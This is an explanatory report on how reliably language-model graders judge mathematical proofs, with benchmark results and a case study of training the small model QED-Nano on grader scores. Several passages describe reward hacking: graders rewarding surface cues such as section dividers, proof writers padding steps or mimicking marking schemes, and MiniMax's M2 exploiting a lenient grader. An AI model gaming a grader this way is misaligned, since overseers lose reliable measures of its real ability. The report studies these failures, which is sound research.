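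Weak graders failed by accepting nearly every step. One solution by Gemini 2.5 Pro treated two polynomials as identical after showing only that they agree at a single point. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning the gap. GPT-OSS-120B's step score rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest, but a majority vote over many quick judgements by a smaller model in the same family barely helped.

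Part of the reason may be that a grader can comment on a step without checking it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, found that when the small model Qwen3-8B missed an error, its comment often just repeated the faulty step and approved it. The model's internal state at the paragraph break before the comment already leaned towards accepting or rejecting. Adding a fixed vector to that state made the model stricter, but it then rejected more correct solutions too. Their full method first estimates whether a solution is correct, then makes the grader stricter or more lenient accordingly. On Hard2Verify, this scored 2.2 points higher than a vote over repeated judgements and used a seventh of the computation.

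### Chunks and modules instead of steps

If each extra judgement adds a chance of a false alarm, a grader could check fewer, larger pieces. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, have the grader read the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stop as soon as it finds an error. That takes at most seven checks, however long the proof is. On 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad problems, GPT-5-mini rejected about 66% of the wrong proofs when it read each proof once and 82% with this method. The share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%, a far smaller loss than in Mahdavi and colleagues' experiment.

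Huang and colleagues also read samples of the proofs that human markers had accepted but the graders rejected. Of the 20 GPT-5 rejections they read, 9 pointed to critical errors that the human markers had missed, 9 to minor flaws, and only 2 were baseless. For Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 were baseless. Human markers' mistakes therefore lower a strong grader's measured recall on such benchmarks, but they explain few of a weak grader's false alarms.

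In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) use a language model to rewrite the proof as self-contained modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The grader checks each module on the assumption that the modules it relies on are correct. In a final call, the model reviews all the objections and decides which are serious. This step replaces the rule that every piece must pass.

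One solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO shows why the premises matter. An early proposition established that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign, but {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second. The grader found the error when the proposition was restated beside the lemma's argument.

On Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs per proof, this modular method found about 90% of the false steps. The same model also found about 90% when it read the solution directly and listed the faulty steps, but the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer sound steps. Barkallah and colleagues also tried grading the original steps one at a time, both in isolation and with the full solution as context, and both versions did worse than the modular method.

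The advantage was larger on research mathematics. GPT-5.5 was tested on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems in which expert referees had found 24 errors. A single step-by-step run found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for direct reading, and about three quarters of the objections were valid with either method. The sample is small, but the all-steps rule should do worst on long research proofs.

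### Rewards for steps

Judging each step could give training a more precise signal. GRPO reinforces every word of an accepted attempt equally, whereas a reward for each step could penalize only the false steps. But in 2025 and 2026, most work on step rewards focused on training graders.

*LeanPRM* (2026) trains a grader to label each numbered step of an ordinary-language proof and then give a verdict. For a proof with an error, the step reward is the share of correct steps that the grader labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. If a proof has eight correct steps and two incorrect ones, a grader that labels seven of the eight and one of the two correctly earns 0.875 × 0.5, or about 0.44. A grader that gives every step the same label earns 0. The step reward makes up 70% of the total, and the final verdict the other 30%. MiniMax also trains its M3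 grader with a reward for locating errors.

In *Proof-RM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a different kind of process reward. Their graders, which they now call ProofVerifier, earn a reward when their true-or-false verdict on a whole proof matches its label. The training set has 20,904 proofs, written by people and by models. Three models together gave five judgements of each proof, and Yang and colleagues kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. They then checked samples by hand and dropped any combination of source, method and model whose labels disagreed too often with the human labels.

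Training on verdicts alone was unstable. Rambling or repetitive reasoning can still end in the right verdict, and rewarding it made the grader's output deteriorate. Yang and colleagues therefore had a second model read the grader's reasoning and flag incoherent output, so that training would not reinforce it. This filter flagged only 0.6% to 2% of outputs. Together with a new way of weighting long and short outputs, it kept training stable for more than 300 updates. But the filter checks only whether the grader's own reasoning is fluent, and the method does not reward or penalise individual steps of a proof.

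Training improved the graders' accuracy on human-labeled proofs, from 71.6% to 76.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version and to 82.4% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The smaller grader is still very lenient for a reward. Yang and colleagues' breakdown of 97 wrong proofs implies that it rejected about 57% of them, up from 44% before training. They have not used it to train a proof writer.

Most published work that rewards a proof writer for each step uses formal software to judge the steps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains a model that writes proofs in Lean. Lean checks each tactic (a command in the proof), and the model receives a reward for each tactic as well as for the whole proof. An error in one tactic also invalidates those after it. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal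 Intermediaries* (2026) comes closer to ordinary language, because its model reasons in prose. The model also writes a structured list of steps, each of which may depend on at most four others, and a formal prover checks every step. The approach requires steps that a prover can handle, and the paper applies it to logic problems.

Very few systems seem to reward each step of an ordinary-language proof using a language model's judgement. QED-Nano, DeepSeekMath-V2 and MiniMax's models all give each attempt a single reward. Pandit and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, step rewards brought only limited gains over rewards for the outcome. They blame the older step graders, called process reward models, which estimated whether a step could lead to the right final answer instead of whether the step was valid. One of the best of these, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 at finding the first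 error on an earlier benchmark and 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

Even with better graders, rewarding each step would have problems. Grades are noisy, and GPT-5 misjudged about one in seven steps in Hard2Verify. A verdict on the whole proof can still be right despite a few such mistakes, but a reward for each step passes every mistake on to the proof writer. Steps also depend on one another. If step 3 is false and step 4 follows from it, rewarding step 4 rewards work built on a false claim, while withholding the reward penalises valid reasoning. Some errors belong to no particular step, as when a proof by cases omits a case but every written step is true.

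Rewards for steps also give the proof writer a reason to change how it divides a proof. If the reward were the share of steps that pass, the flawed odd-number proof would score 3 out of 4, and adding six trivial true lines would raise that to 9 out of 10. Requiring every step to pass removes this incentive, but every extra step then risks a false alarm, so the proof writer would do better with fewer, longer steps, which are harder to check.

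## How often strong graders accept wrong proofs

QED-Nano, DeepSeekMath-V2 and MiniMax's models all give each attempt one score, so the error rate on whole proofs matters most for them. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reported the most favourable figures, with the best models judging proofs about as well as people do. Later tests on harder proofs found much higher error rates.

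### The Open Proof Corpus

Thirteen markers, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their country's selection, spent four weeks labelling 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect. Six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written the proofs for 1,010 competition problems, mostly at high-school level. The markers judged 43% of the proofs correct.

Two markers independently labelled about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. This is a rate of agreement, though Mahdavi and colleagues quote it as the accuracy of a human marker. The markers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is wrong with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, then (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which gives p ≈ 0.05, so each marker is right about 95% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because most disagreements came from an error that one marker had overlooked, and both markers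 will sometimes overlook the same error.

Dekoninck and colleagues then had models judge 292 of the proofs, 36% of them correct. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label:

| Grader | One judgement | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3 | 90.8 |
| Grok 4 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | 88.1 |
| OPC-R1-8B | 83.8 | 88.1 |
| o3 | 83.1 | 84.3 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 70.7 | 71.3 |
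| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4 | 60.8 |
| Rejecting every proof | 64 | 64 |

A majority vote of GPT-5's judgements matched the labels as often as one human marker matched another. But accuracy combines two kinds of error, accepting wrong proofs and rejecting correct ones. GPT-5's single judgements disagreed with about 31 labels, and about 187 of the proofs were wrong, so its false-acceptance rate could be anywhere from 0 to 17%.

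Dekoninck and colleagues built a small grader, OPC-R1-8B, from R1-Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it by GRPO on other proofs from the corpus, using the human labels to set the reward. Training raised its accuracy by 13 points on single judgements and 17 points on majority votes. The test proofs came from the same pool as the training proofs, which probably inflates these gains. The gain was smaller on proofs from elsewhere, but still present.

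Three of the four models that judged both their own and each other's proofs were least accurate on their own proofs. o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and about 85% to 88% of the others'. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 79.4% of its own and 91.6% of o3's. Models seem to have trouble recognising their own mistakes, which is a problem for any method that has a model grade its own work.

### High scores from surface features

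A grader can do well on this test without following the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues used a small model to turn each problem and proof into a list of numbers (an embedding), then trained a simple two-layer classifier to predict the label from it. The classifier was right on 75.3% of the test proofs, nearly five percentage points better than Claude Sonnet 4.

They also tried a simple rule that rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", accepts any other proof whose text contains the divider "---", and rejects the rest. This rule was right 65% of the time, ahead of GPT-4.1 and the untrained Qwen3-8B. It works because models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with that divider. The rule is only about one point better than rejecting everything, so the embedding classifier is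 the stronger evidence. A grader that learned such a shortcut would make a poor reward, because a proof writer can add dividers far more easily than it can repair an argument.

Mahdavi and colleagues therefore built a second test in which surface features should not help. They took 19 hard competition problems with numerical answers and, for each problem, collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. A solution with a wrong answer can't be sound, so accepting one is a false acceptance. Accepting solutions at random would give a precision of 50%.

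They used both tests to find out what their trained version of Qwen3-30B had learned. Precision and recall are percentages, and the "lenient" and "strict" instructions are two prompts that other researchers had written:

| Instructions and training | Precision, MathArena proofs | Recall, MathArena proofs | Precision, numerical answers | Recall, numerical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, untrained | 22.9 | 99.96 | 60.4 | 67.4 |
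| Lenient, trained | 54.0 | 94.6 | 62.6 | 17.2 |
| Strict, untrained | 57.6 | 87.1 | 64.9 | 15.5 |
| Strict, trained | 49.7 | 95.8 | 66.3 | 22.7 |

Training more than doubled the lenient grader's precision on proofs, but raised its precision on numerical answers by only about two points, which is within the noise. The grader had become stricter with right and wrong answers alike. The figures imply that it accepted about 67% of the right answers and 44% of the wrong ones before training, and about 17% and 10% afterwards. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it learned to notice the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, and to be more cautious, without getting better at checking the mathematics.

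The rows for the strict instructions support this reading. After training, the grader with lenient instructions performed about as well as the untrained grader with strict instructions, and the grader with strict instructions became slightly less precise on proofs. However, the training set had only about 3,000 proofs, many of them fairly easy, so a larger set of harder proofs might improve a grader more.

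### GPT-5 on two hard olympiad problems

Mahdavi and colleagues found that GPT-5 accepted seven of 48 proofs, all 48 of which contained critical errors. They wanted to compare ways of choosing the best of many proofs, and hoped to save human effort by having GPT-5 mark the results. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the proofs, 24 for each of the two hardest problems of the 2025 USAMO, Problems 5 and 6.

GPT-5's accuracy of 85% was close to its score on the Open Proof Corpus, even though its precision was zero. Taking a majority of five judgements didn't solve the problem, and neither did showing GPT-5 a correct solution. Majority voting reduces random mistakes, so GPT-5 probably makes these errors consistently.

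GPT-OSS-120B is much weaker than GPT-5, so a grader can be much stronger than the proof writer and still miss its errors. Selection may have made these errors harder to catch, because the methods under comparison produce many attempts and keep the one that a grader prefers, which favours wrong proofs that look right. Training a proof writer against a grader also favours such proofs. Two problems are too few to estimate a reliable rate.

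### University-level proofs

*QEDBENCH* tested graders on upper-undergraduate and early graduate mathematics. It has 272 problems in ten subjects, drawn from graduate textbooks and qualifying exams and reworded to make memorised solutions less useful. Five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote proofs, and experts gave each a score between 0 and 1. Two experts scored each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, and 67.7% did.

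Seven models then graded the same proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, passed 74.8% of them.

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts'. But it passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed, so its errors partly cancelled out in the overall rate. A laboratory that monitored only its grader's pass rate could easily miss these errors.

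The graders overscored proofs most in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs about 0.15 too low, apparently because they penalised routine steps that experts take for granted. This pattern is partly because models write worse proofs in combinatorics (Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 27.3% of the time there, compared with 100% in differential equations), and a proof that deserves a low score leaves more room for overscoring. It is still a problem for training, because overscoring is greatest in the subjects with the most wrong proofs.

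Changing the rubric had little effect on the best grader, GPT-5.2 Pro. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' scores under the experts' rubric and 0.67 under one that penalised unproved use of advanced theorems. Strict wording had a large effect on the small model Qwen3-30B, but it made that model look for gaps everywhere, while the second rubric mainly restricted which theorems a proof could use without proving them.

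Scores from Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick also rose with the density of LaTeX, the typesetting code for formulas, though the correlations were weak (about 0.16). GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such effect. Unlike Dekoninck and colleagues, *QEDBENCH* found almost no bias towards proofs by models from the grader's own family, after controlling for the quality of the proofs. The two papers measured different things, since a model can be worse at judging its own proofs without being more generous to them.

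### AdvancedMathBench and a grader with eight votes

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) is the hardest of these tests. It has 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral qualifying-exam level. Experts checked each proof from beginning to end and separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from slips that a small correction would fix.

Kong and colleagues chose the proofs for their difficulty. They had an open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judge each candidate several times and kept proofs on which its verdicts varied. The test therefore contains few proofs that are obviously right or wrong, and error rates on it should be higher than on an ordinary sample. The last column shows how well each model writes proofs itself, as the percentage of 200 undergraduate problems that it solved:

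| Grader | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Own proofs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 46.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.3% | 4.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 59.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best proof writer in the table but accepted more wrong proofs than any other model. Across eleven models and 31 doctoral-level problems, better proof writers tended to be better at rejecting wrong proofs (rank correlation 0.78), but they also tended to reject more correct ones. In 94 of its 95 false rejections, GPT-5.5 treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error.

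Two thirds of the wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted contained reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps and false claims. Another 22% were incomplete or had a faulty structure. GPT-5.5 seldom makes structural errors when it writes a proof (2 of its 94 failures), so a model that avoids an error in its own proofs may still miss it when grading.

Graders sometimes reject a wrong proof without giving an adequate reason. Kong and colleagues tested for this by having a second model compare each grader's explanation with the experts' analysis, a check known as meta-verification. Of all the wrong proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 73% but gave an adequate reason for only 55%. A training reward based only on the verdict would count the other 18% as successes.

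They used this check to train a grader of their own, starting from Intern-S2-Preview-35B and about 2,000 expert-labelled proofs. The table follows its results on 94 held-out proofs as they added each component:

| Grader | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.4% | 23.9% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 32.7% | 34.5% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the explanation too | 27.9% | 33.9% | 69.0 |
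| More expert-labelled proofs | 20.2% | 43.2% | 66.4 |
| Added correct proofs | 23.0% | 18.6% | 79.1 |
| Eight judgements, all must accept | 15.0% | 20.6% | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5, one judgement | 20.0% | 36.8% | 70.6 |

As on Hard2Verify, balanced F1 counts both wrong proofs accepted and correct proofs rejected. Adding correct proofs to the training data helped most. Most of the expert-labelled proofs were wrong, and training on them had made the grader reject too many proofs. To get correct ones, Kong and colleagues had models repair wrong proofs using the experts' corrections. They kept the repairs, about 1,200, that strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 accepted.

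The trained grader scored 11.5 points higher than GPT-5.5, but it judged each proof eight times and GPT-5.5 judged each once. With a single judgement, it accepted 23% of the wrong proofs and GPT-5.5 accepted 20%. Its advantage came from recognising correct proofs, and it accepted fewer wrong ones than GPT-5.5 only under the unanimity rule (a form of pessimistic aggregation). The test has only 94 proofs, so a five-point gap in either error rate amounts to a few proofs. Those proofs were not in the training set, but other proofs of the same problems may have been.

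Requiring all eight judgements to accept a proof helped less than one might expect. Wrong proofs had a 23% chance of passing each judgement, so almost none would have passed all eight if the judgements had been independent. In fact, 15% did, so most wrong proofs that passed a given judgement also passed the other seven.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 seem to be the newest models that anyone has tested this way. Stronger models have come out since, and they may well make fewer mistakes.

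### Planted errors

The October 2026 study *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* took the official solutions to the 2025 USAMO and planted mistakes that should cost a known number of points. The most common mistakes were logical gaps, followed by misapplied theorems. Two experts graded each of the 48 resulting solutions, then 20 models graded them out of seven.

The study's main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences most. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.76. No model reached 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education, even when given the marking scheme and the official solution. Without them, the best model reached 0.53.

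A grader with the official solution could compare each flawed proof with the text it came from. Even so, on single runs Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 points too many on average and GPT-5 gave 1.0 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. The study did not collect accept-or-reject verdicts, so these figures can't be converted into false-acceptance rates, but the generous graders clearly missed some of the planted errors.

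Without the scheme and the solution, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek's models gave scores that were too low, whereas all six graders in the ProofBench experiments had given scores that were too high. One possible explanation is that newer graders find an error but, without a scheme, give too little credit for the correct work around it.

The researchers reduced this generosity by having the model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then, in a separate role, repeatedly rate how fair those arguments were. An algorithm assigned more of the ratings to the most promising grades. Gemini 3 Pro's average excess fell from about 1.4 points to 0.3, and its kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, already the best of the four models in this comparison, did no better than with a majority vote. The method also needs the official solution.

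### Research proofs

Evidence on research mathematics is thinner. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested graders on 21 proofs, 10 of them invalid. Three baseline graders repeatedly accepted invalid proofs and also raised pedantic objections to valid ones. A stricter step-by-step system found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs but accepted only 8 of the 11 valid ones. It had trouble with conventions that specialists leave unstated. It once objected that a matrix might have zeros on its diagonal. The written definition allows this, but experts in that area assume the diagonal has no zeros.

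False alarms like this waste an expert's time if the expert has to review them, so *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets an explicit limit on false rejections. Its grader proposes errors at several levels of detail and rejects a proof only if an independent check confirms at least one of them. This is nearly the opposite of accepting a proof only if every judgement is favourable. It suits a mathematician with limited time, but false acceptances usually do more harm when the grade is used as a training reward.

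### What changes the error rate

The share of correct proofs has the largest and most predictable effect. The next table takes error rates from the tests above, plus GPT-OSS-120B's on ProofBench, and computes what fraction of accepted proofs would be correct if half of all proofs were correct and if only 5% were:

| Grader and test | Wrong proofs accepted | Precision, half correct | Precision, 5% correct |
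|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, ProofBench | 8% | 91% | 34% |
| Trained grader with eight votes, AdvancedMathBench | 15% | 84% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5, AdvancedMathBench | 27% | 75% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, QEDBENCH | 38% | 71% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, AdvancedMathBench | 62% | 61% | 8% |

If only 5% of attempts are correct, most of the proofs that each of these graders accepts are wrong. This assumes that the graders' error rates stay the same as the share of correct proofs falls, which may not be true.

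How often a grader accepts wrong proofs seems to depend more on how plausible the proofs are than on how advanced the mathematics is. GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 8% of the wrong proofs in ProofBench and 61% in AdvancedMathBench. The prompts differed, but a gap that large must come mainly from the proofs. Half of the ProofBench proofs scored 1 out of 7 or less, while Kong and colleagues had filtered the obvious failures out of AdvancedMathBench. On AdvancedMathBench's doctoral-level subset, ten of the eleven models rejected a larger share of wrong proofs for the right reason than on the whole set. GPT-5.5 became too strict on this subset, accepting only 53% of the correct proofs, compared with 79% overall.

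A stronger proof writer produces more correct proofs, which raises the grader's precision, but its remaining mistakes are probably harder to see. Direct evidence on the net effect is limited. ProofGrader's average error was much smaller on proofs by weak models, but mostly because those proofs deserved 0. In the Open Proof Corpus, a grader's accuracy depended more on whether it had written the proof itself than on which other model had written it. None of these tests used proofs from a writer trained against the grader being tested, which are the proofs a grader has to judge when it is used as a training reward.

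## QED-Nano: a small model trained on marking-scheme scores

By March 2026, a team from Carnegie Mellon University, Hugging Face, ETH Zurich and Project Numina had used a grader's scores to train *QED-Nano*, a small model that writes proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tool. They published the model, the problems and the code. QED-Nano started as a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, about 170 times fewer than DeepSeekMath-V2. The team tested the model after each stage of training, so their results show roughly what training on the grader's scores added.

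### The problems and their marking schemes

The team took problems from two public collections, one of Art of Problem Solving forum posts and one of official olympiad solutions. They removed problems with images, easy contest questions and pure computations. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, then flagged doubtful problem statements, solutions with large gaps, and threads in which other users had pointed out a mistake. The team also dropped all problems from 2025 competitions and any worded like a benchmark problem, to keep test problems out of the training set. About 5,000 problems remained.

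Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each one, in the seven-point format that Ma and colleagues used for ProofBench. In one of the published examples, a sequence starts at 1, and each new term is the number of divisors of the previous term plus a fixed number c. With c = 3 the sequence runs 1, 4, 6, 7, 5, 5, 5 and so on. The task is to prove that the sequence always ends up repeating. Writing d(m) for the number of divisors of m, the scheme gives:

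- 1 point for the inequality d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1, or a stronger one;
- 2 points for using it to show that a large term must be followed by a smaller one;
- 2 points for concluding that the terms never exceed some limit;
- 1 point for arguing that some value must therefore occur twice;
- 1 point for noting that each term determines the next, so the sequence cycles from then on.

The following short proof earns all seven points. Apart from m itself, no divisor of m is larger than m/2, so d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1, and each term is at most c + 1 more than half the previous one. If a term is at most 2c + 2, so is the next. The first term is 1, so no term exceeds 2c + 2. Some value must then recur, and the sequence repeats from there. The marking scheme caps a proof at 5 points if it establishes this bound but then declares the sequence periodic without justification.

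The marking scheme lists arguments that earn no marks. One is the tempting but wrong argument that the sequence can't grow forever because every integer m larger than 2 has fewer than m divisors. This fact shows only that each term is less than the previous one plus c, so the sequence could still grow forever. Because the scheme describes the mistake, the grader only has to recognise it, which is easier than finding it. This probably helps a small model grade olympiad proofs.

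Experts checked the ProofBench schemes, but the QED-Nano paper reports no such check of its own schemes, and one of its published examples contradicts itself. The problem asks for the number of pairs of grid paths that never meet. The scheme gives 1 point for computing that there are 4,900 pairs in total, but also says that this computation is worth nothing if the attempt gets no further. If the grader gives one attempt this point and the other fifteen in a group of sixteen score 0, GRPO reinforces that attempt as strongly as it would a perfect proof among fifteen zeros.

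### Choosing a fast grader

Each training step produced 1,024 attempts to score, so the grader had to be fast as well as accurate. The team considered models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families with fewer than 120 billion active parameters. The Qwen3 models could not reliably apply every part of a marking scheme, which left GPT-OSS.

The team measured the grader's error in a way that suits GRPO. For each problem, they subtracted the grader's average score from its score for each proof, did the same with a set of reference scores, and took the average distance between the results. Suppose the reference scores are 7, 1, 0 and 0, and the grader gives 7, 3, 1 and 1. The plain average error is 1, but this measure gives 0.5 because it removes the overscoring common to the whole group, which has no effect on training.

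Their first test used 438 proofs of 22 competition problems, which human markers had scored for MathArena. They gave GPT-OSS-20B five sets of instructions from earlier work. The error ranged from 1.57 down to 1.21, and the best result came from a strict version of the ProofBench instructions. For the second test, they took 60 problems from the training set and had the untrained 4-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-30B write proofs. Gemini 3 Pro supplied the reference scores. These were the errors with the strict instructions:

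| Grader | Marking scheme only | Scheme and reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning | 1.16 | 1.24 |

The larger model was only 0.03 points better, so the team used GPT-OSS-20B with medium reasoning. They gave it no reference solution because adding one to the marking scheme made the grader slightly worse, as in most of Ma and colleagues' tests.

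The second test measures agreement with Gemini, which also wrote the marking schemes, so it would not detect Gemini's own blind spots. An error of 1.2 points is also large for this proof writer, which averaged about 1.4 points out of 7 on the benchmarks the team used before training.

The strict instructions are also inconsistent. They keep ProofGrader's rule of giving equivalent points to valid alternative methods, but tell the grader to "auto-penalize" a proof that omits a step in the marking scheme. If the grader follows the second instruction, the proof writer will learn to stay close to the reference solution. The team do not report testing this.

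### Which problems the model practised on

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. The team therefore had the untrained model attempt each problem 128 times, graded the attempts with GPT-OSS-20B, and removed the problems that the model never solved or solved at least 70% of the time. Most of the remaining problems were hard.

Using the training grader as the filter can leave problems in the training set that the model can't solve. Suppose the grader passes 1% of the model's wrong proofs on such a problem. If these errors are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one of the 128 attempts will pass and the problem will stay in the training set. Only wrong proofs can then earn full marks on it.

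In training, the model made 16 attempts at each problem. The team compared 4, 8 and 16 attempts and chose 16 because it left only 2–3% of problems without a successful attempt. They limited each attempt to 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was enough for 95% of the original model's attempts. In Hugging Face's *QED Math Environment*, a version of the grading code for other developers, the reward is the score divided by seven. The program removes the model's reasoning so that the grader receives only the finished proof.

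### Imitation first, then reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning worked on the original model, but the team got better results by first training it to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2, which wrote 7,500 proofs of 4,300 problems. In their main account, the team kept the wrong proofs too, since these might still teach proof writing. In an appendix, however, they report that a smaller set of 4,300 correct proofs, one per problem, worked better, and that they started reinforcement learning from the model trained on that set.

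Imitation training made the model's outputs too long and repetitive. No training example was longer than 45,000 tokens, yet the model often wrote hundreds of thousands, especially when it was failing, and repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Early in reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that exceeded the limit was often about 60%, so much of the computation produced no finished proof to grade.

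Hard problems can need more than 50,000 tokens of reasoning, but training on much longer attempts is unstable. The team instead used Reasoning Cache, in which the model reasons for a while, a second small model summarises its progress, and the first model starts again from the problem and the summary. Training used three such rounds, each short enough for ordinary GRPO. A model trained this way did about as well in a single round as one trained without Reasoning Cache, but it improved more with further rounds.

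### What each stage added

The team tested the model on three benchmarks. IMO-ProofBench has 60 proof problems in the style of the IMO, and IMO-AnswerBench has 400 olympiad problems with definite answers. The third was ProofBench, used here as a set of problems to solve. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs. The figures are percentages of the available marks, averaged over three runs for the two proof benchmarks:

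| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 4-billion-parameter model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With extra computation at test time | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.1 | 47.5 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7 | 66.7 | 83.2 |

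On IMO-ProofBench, imitation nearly doubled the score and reinforcement learning added half a point, well within the variation between runs. On ProofBench, imitation added about 14 points and reinforcement learning about 12. On IMO-AnswerBench, almost all of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

The team does not explain why results on the two proof benchmarks differ. One possible reason is that the ProofBench evaluation closely resembles the training reward. Both use marking schemes in the same format and related instructions, so the model may have learned to write what earns marks from this kind of grader. Reinforcement learning also shortened the model's rambling attempts, which would raise scores even if its mathematical ability had not improved.

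The 10-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench is the best evidence that the model became better at mathematics. The benchmark marks final answers right or wrong, so a persuasive style cannot raise the score. The model improved on it even though its training set contained proof problems and its reward came from a proof grader. Some of the gain may also come from finishing more attempts.

### Extra computation at test time

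The team compared several ways to use more computation on each IMO-ProofBench problem. Reasoning Cache uses the same rounds of summarising and continuing as in training. The DeepSeek method has the model write several proofs, grade each one repeatedly, and improve the best using the model's own criticisms. Recursive self-aggregation (RSA) also starts with several proofs, then writes new ones, each drawing on a few of the old ones chosen at random. A language model then judges a knockout tournament to select the final proof.

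| Method | Score | Tokens per problem | Points gained per extra 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40.0% | 94,000 | |
| Reasoning Cache, three rounds | 44.0% | 237,000 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek method | 54.0% | 1,606,000 | 0.9 |
| RSA | 56.9% | 2,046,000 | 0.9 |

RSA gains 17 points for about 22 times as many tokens. The DeepSeek method uses fewer tokens than RSA but suits only proofs. On IMO-AnswerBench, it lowered QED-Nano's score from 66.3% to 58.3%, because its instructions are to reject solutions that skip details, and many of those have the right answer.

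With RSA, QED-Nano roughly matches DeepSeekMath-V2 in the team's results, but the comparison is uneven because the larger model apparently had no such search. With its own lengthy search, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 80.2% on IMO-ProofBench under expert grading, according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It is fairer to conclude that a very small model can match a large one when it uses much more computation.

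Further training might not be able to build these gains into the model itself. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) describes a search method that called a 1.7-billion-parameter model 85 times per problem and reached 43.6% on competition mathematics. The same model, trained to imitate records of those searches in one pass, levelled off near 36%. A 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap.

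### The check for reward hacking

MiniMax found that its M2 model learned to exploit a lenient grader, so the QED-Nano team looked for the same problem. One member with long experience of marking model-written proofs graded a sample and compared the scores with Gemini 3 Pro's. This person found no clear evidence of reward hacking. They agreed with Gemini's scores on most problems, thought them slightly too high on some, and disagreed sharply on one.

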